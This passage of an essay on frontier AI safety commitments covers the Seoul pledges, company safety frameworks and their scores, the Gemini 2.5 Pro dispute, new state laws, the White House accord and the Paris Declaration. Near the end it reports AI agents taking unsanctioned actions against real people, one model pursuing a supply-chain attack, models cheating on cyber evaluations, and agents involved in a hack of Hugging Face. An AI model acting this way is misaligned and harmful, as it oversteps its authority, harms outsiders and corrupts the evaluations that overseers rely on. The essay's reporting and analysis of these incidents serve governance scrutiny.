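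Vague promises are harder for outsiders to fix. Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so a reviewer could not find it in breach whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies replace such clauses with commitments to consult experts under specified conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more broadly that auditors with deep, secure access to private information verify companies' safety claims and also judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. That would stop a company from passing merely because it had promised very little.

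### What the public, governments and outside experts learn

Paragraph VII covers what companies tell the public and what they share in confidence, and paragraph VIII covers how outsiders take part. Most of the frameworks in the Oxford memo have a section on transparency. Meta publishes model cards, and OpenAI commits to disclosing some information on tests and safeguards when a model passes its "high" threshold. Companies decide how much detail to give, and may redact or summarise to protect their security or intellectual property. Ziosi and colleagues ask for clear rules on redaction. Without them, readers can't tell whether a company left out a result because it would help an attacker or because it was embarrassing.

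Confidential sharing can partly solve this, because a government can see what the public can't. The UK and Republic of Korea governments worded the duty so that it covers sharing with "trusted actors", including the company's home government or a body that government appoints, "as appropriate". Most of the signatories that developed the leading models are American, so AISI can ask to see their models as a trusted actor but not as their home government.

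The roles of outside experts vary widely. At Anthropic and Microsoft they give input and feedback, while OpenAI also refers to third-party evaluations and stress tests of its safeguards. In this respect the frameworks go further than general risk standards, which rarely include such testing. The frameworks differ on what triggers outside testing, and Ziosi and colleagues want companies to define those triggers in advance.

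Companies also need rules for changing the framework itself. In the worked example, the model at 42% would have passed if the company had raised the threshold from 40% to 45% and given its reasons, as the Seoul text asks. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, from the risks it assesses before release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that some experts praised OpenAI's openness about its revisions and that others found the revisions alarming. Both reactions make sense, since a company can be open about weakening its policy. Under the ISO standards, a company should continually improve how suitable, adequate and effective its risk management is, which is more demanding than explaining each revision.

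### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it available to all its free users within days, without publishing a safety report. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not answered when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

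The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, it did not mention any outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

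On 29 August the activist group PauseAI UK released an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of breaking paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, and quoted its promises to test before deployment and to be transparent with the public. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The others it named were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March. AISI's findings therefore could not have informed the decision to release the model, though they could still have led Google to fix or withdraw it.

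The wording of the commitments partly supports each side. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment, and Google says it did one. The company has to consider outside results only "as appropriate", and PauseAI accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of this paragraph. The text doesn't define deployment. The parliamentarians reasonably count a model as deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever its maker calls it.

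Google has a good case on publication if the commitments are read literally. The promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and limitations is in the preamble, and neither the preamble nor paragraph VII sets a deadline, so a report that arrives five weeks late still counts. Critics can answer that people need to know about a model's dangers when they start using it, and that the promise would mean very little if a company could report whenever it liked. Paragraph VII also doesn't clearly entitle AISI to early access, because Google's home government is the US government, not the UK's.

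Paragraph VIII is harder for Google, and the critics seem to have the stronger argument here, at least for the months before Google's statement to TIME. Signatories are to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" make this duty very easy to meet, yet Google had left a direct question about government testing unanswered in April. Google could argue that the paragraph calls for a general account of its process, not a list of testers for each release, and the text allows that reading.

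Google's defenders can also point out that other signatories disclosed less. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's argument relies on the limit in the commitments' definition of frontier AI. These comparisons don't show that Google kept its promise, but they make it odd that only Google received the letter. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also aware of other apparent violations and had chosen Google because Google DeepMind's headquarters were nearby, in London.

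Under the letter's three demands, Google would count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. These changes would remove most of the ambiguity. The timetable is the hardest to get right, because a report due on release day might push staff to rush their tests, while one due a month later would leave people using the model for that month without knowing the results.

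## What the companies delivered, and what followed up to December 2026

By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, twelve signatories had published a safety framework, though xAI's was still a draft. METR lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai). The other two fall between these groups. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still listed the same twelve companies as having published a framework and the same six as having published none.

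The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the frameworks in a public tracker. Its author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, but found both compliance and quality much worse than hoped. Supporters of voluntary frameworks had expected companies to compete on safety to win staff and public trust, or at least to try out practices that lawmakers could later adopt. Neither the competition nor the experimentation works well if the frameworks differ mainly in how vague they are.

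Some of the documents also included conditions that would let a company do less, which the Seoul text does not provide for. Meta limited its protections against theft to what was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The companies had not made their Seoul promises conditional on each other's behaviour, though Google had a reason to do so, since some safeguards do little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them.

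### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions, and the more important criteria within each dimension count for more. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

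For example, Anthropic scored 100% on testing frequency because it set intervals in both time and computing power. Naver got 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each scored 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

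| Dimension | Median | Best company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that copies the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion. Its governance would combine G42's management risk committee and annual external audits, OpenAI's safety advisory group and Anthropic's risk officer. It would score 75% on governance, while the median real company scores 20%. Across all four dimensions it would score 54%, three times the median.

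Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap exists because AI companies haven't adopted established practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Risk analysis may require new methods. Even the imaginary company scores only 39% on it, possibly because nobody yet has a good way to set and measure an acceptable level of AI risk.

Some of the lowest scores were for work on the most serious dangers. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a workstream dedicated to this, but its later one does not. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they intended to do. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

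The benchmark comes from SaferAI's own earlier framework, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, so a total of 18% doesn't mean that a company manages 18% of its risk. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The rankings depend on what graders count. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at safety work outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

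The gap between the median and the combined best is more informative, because it measures companies against commitments that their peers have already made. Even so, a company can more easily make strong promises about what it will do on reaching a threshold when its models are far from it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five developers that Stelling and colleagues treat as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

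### Why a written promise may not match conduct

The study scores what companies wrote, so scores will be too low for a company with careful staff and a thin document, and too high for one that ignores its impressive document. Even a company that follows its document can score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything, because the criteria cover whether a threshold exists but not whether it is a good one.

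xAI shows how far text and conduct can diverge. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Its February draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI may have decided that they were badly chosen, as some probably were, but it removed them just after a model had passed them.

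Two of the twelve companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may notify" them.

Google DeepMind's third version, of September 2025, made similar changes. The second version set one threshold at a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third refers only to "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and a promise to update safety cases with a statement that it may update them "if deemed necessary". Companies can have good reasons for such edits and may keep stricter rules internally, but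 without a record of the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether an edit corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

### Whether companies still promise to stop

Among the four best-known developers, the Seoul promise to stop has become weaker or easier to avoid.

Anthropic made the clearest change. In February 2026 it released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitments to pause even if competitors did not. The scores above are for version 2.2 and don't reflect this change. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for publishing its reasoning at length. In discussing the change, they mention the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If crossing a threshold meant halting the company's main project while its rivals carried on, staff would be under great pressure to choose a smaller safety margin.

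That argument is serious, but accepting it removes most of the point of fixing a threshold in advance. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Seoul preamble calls for, but the change is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, under which the promise to stop doesn't depend on anyone else stopping.

OpenAI's first framework had a fixed cut-off for deployment. The 2025 version makes leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". A board committee can reverse those decisions, which is a real check, but a fixed rule no longer determines whether a model is deployed.

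The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify deploying a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. The second version had no such provision. The company gave no clear reason for adding one, though the Frontier Model Forum's worry about handicapping careful developers is an obvious candidate.

Meta's "uniquely enable" test has had a similar effect from the start, because a model would not meet it if a rival's model already gave an attacker the same help. Together, these clauses let every company's standard fall with the lowest one in the group, even though each clause may look reasonable alone.

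### From promise to legal duty

Lawmakers have meanwhile required the largest developers to have safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. This keeps the central idea of the Seoul commitments and adds a regulator that can find a framework inadequate. Giving a framework to the AI Office does not make it public, however, so the public may learn less than was intended at Seoul.

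California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. The frameworks must also cover models used only inside the company, which the Seoul commitments do not specifically mention. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is small for companies of this size, but the Seoul commitments carry no penalty.

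Each company writes the rules that it can be fined for breaking. The law is unclear about what counts as a violation, and "may notify" is much harder to violate than "will notify immediately". Fining companies for broken promises without setting a minimum standard for those promises therefore gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than the company's scaling policy. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

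Plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI have already invoked SB 53, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The suit concerns the involvement of autonomous OpenAI agents in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a computer fraud statute, but cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

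Laws in two more states, New York and Illinois, take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news service The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments left such outside checks optional. The audits will be more useful if they assess whether the frameworks are adequate as well as whether developers comply with them.

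### The White House accord

The US federal government still relies on voluntary pledges. In August 2026 it met the leading companies to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy about it. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, had called for companies to explain themselves publicly.

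At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a public "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. All six are also Seoul signatories. Amazon and Microsoft signed in Seoul but did not join the new commitment.

As Duball describes it, the accord commits companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to keep models from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't. Outsiders are to assess the companies, and an independent board committee is to review reports on their progress.

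Like the Seoul commitments, the accord relies on companies to police themselves. Its additions target weak points in the Seoul text, which did not mention alignment and let a company give outsiders no role. But Duball's account of the four points includes no thresholds and no promise to stop. The accord seems to strengthen checks on companies while leaving open what they have to achieve.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the six companies agreed in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the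 standards, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work.

The accord also has no announced means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to "get into these models" because they are so complex. If he is right, the outside auditors on whom the pledge depends would find it hard to do their work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with questions left open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes nearly the opposite view, that only robust liability,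 regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters the accord was "a start".

The New York Times had just given Pascal's side some support by reporting that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. An internal safety team, which the accord now requires, would not have helped if executives could ignore the team too.

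### AISI returns to best practice

On 12 October 2026, twenty months after its report on safety frameworks, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The post argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

AISI had met this problem in its own work. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on). In July it had also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

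These findings are a problem for frameworks built around the decision to release a model. In the worked example, the most dangerous version of the model, the one without refusal training, existed only inside the company. If that version can attack outsiders during a test, the harm happens before anyone compares the score with a threshold. And if the model cheats, the score may not measure the ability the threshold refers to.

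AISI's new work builds on paragraph V of the Seoul commitments, which covers best practice. It focuses less on what a company should write in a policy and more on technical practices and controls during development. AISI doesn't seek to mandate these practices, but it hopes they could later inform formal technical standards. Auditors and regulators could then check a company against those standards as well as its own policy.

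### The Paris Declaration and Britain's missing powers

Nine governments and nine companies signed another pledge in Paris on 9 November 2026. The text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". Companies with very different thresholds would then use the same methods and, ideally, get comparable results.

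Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, the period that worries AISI. This differs from the Seoul promise because having a way to shut a model down does not commit a company to using it at any particular level of risk. The declaration goes further than Seoul on governance, by adding independent oversight, and on standards, by having signatories accept the oversight of national authorities. Its wording on outside evaluation is familiar, with developers supporting it "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements".

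Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were the only five Seoul signatories to sign the common framework. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did the governments of the United States or South Korea, Britain's co-host in 2024. Mistral signed without having published the framework of its own that it promised in Seoul.

Britain signed too, but no law lets it hold companies to either pledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the labs' goodwill. Nine days after the Paris signing, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists what British rules lack, including a definition of acceptable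 risk, legal powers of access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal deployment, and a power to stop.
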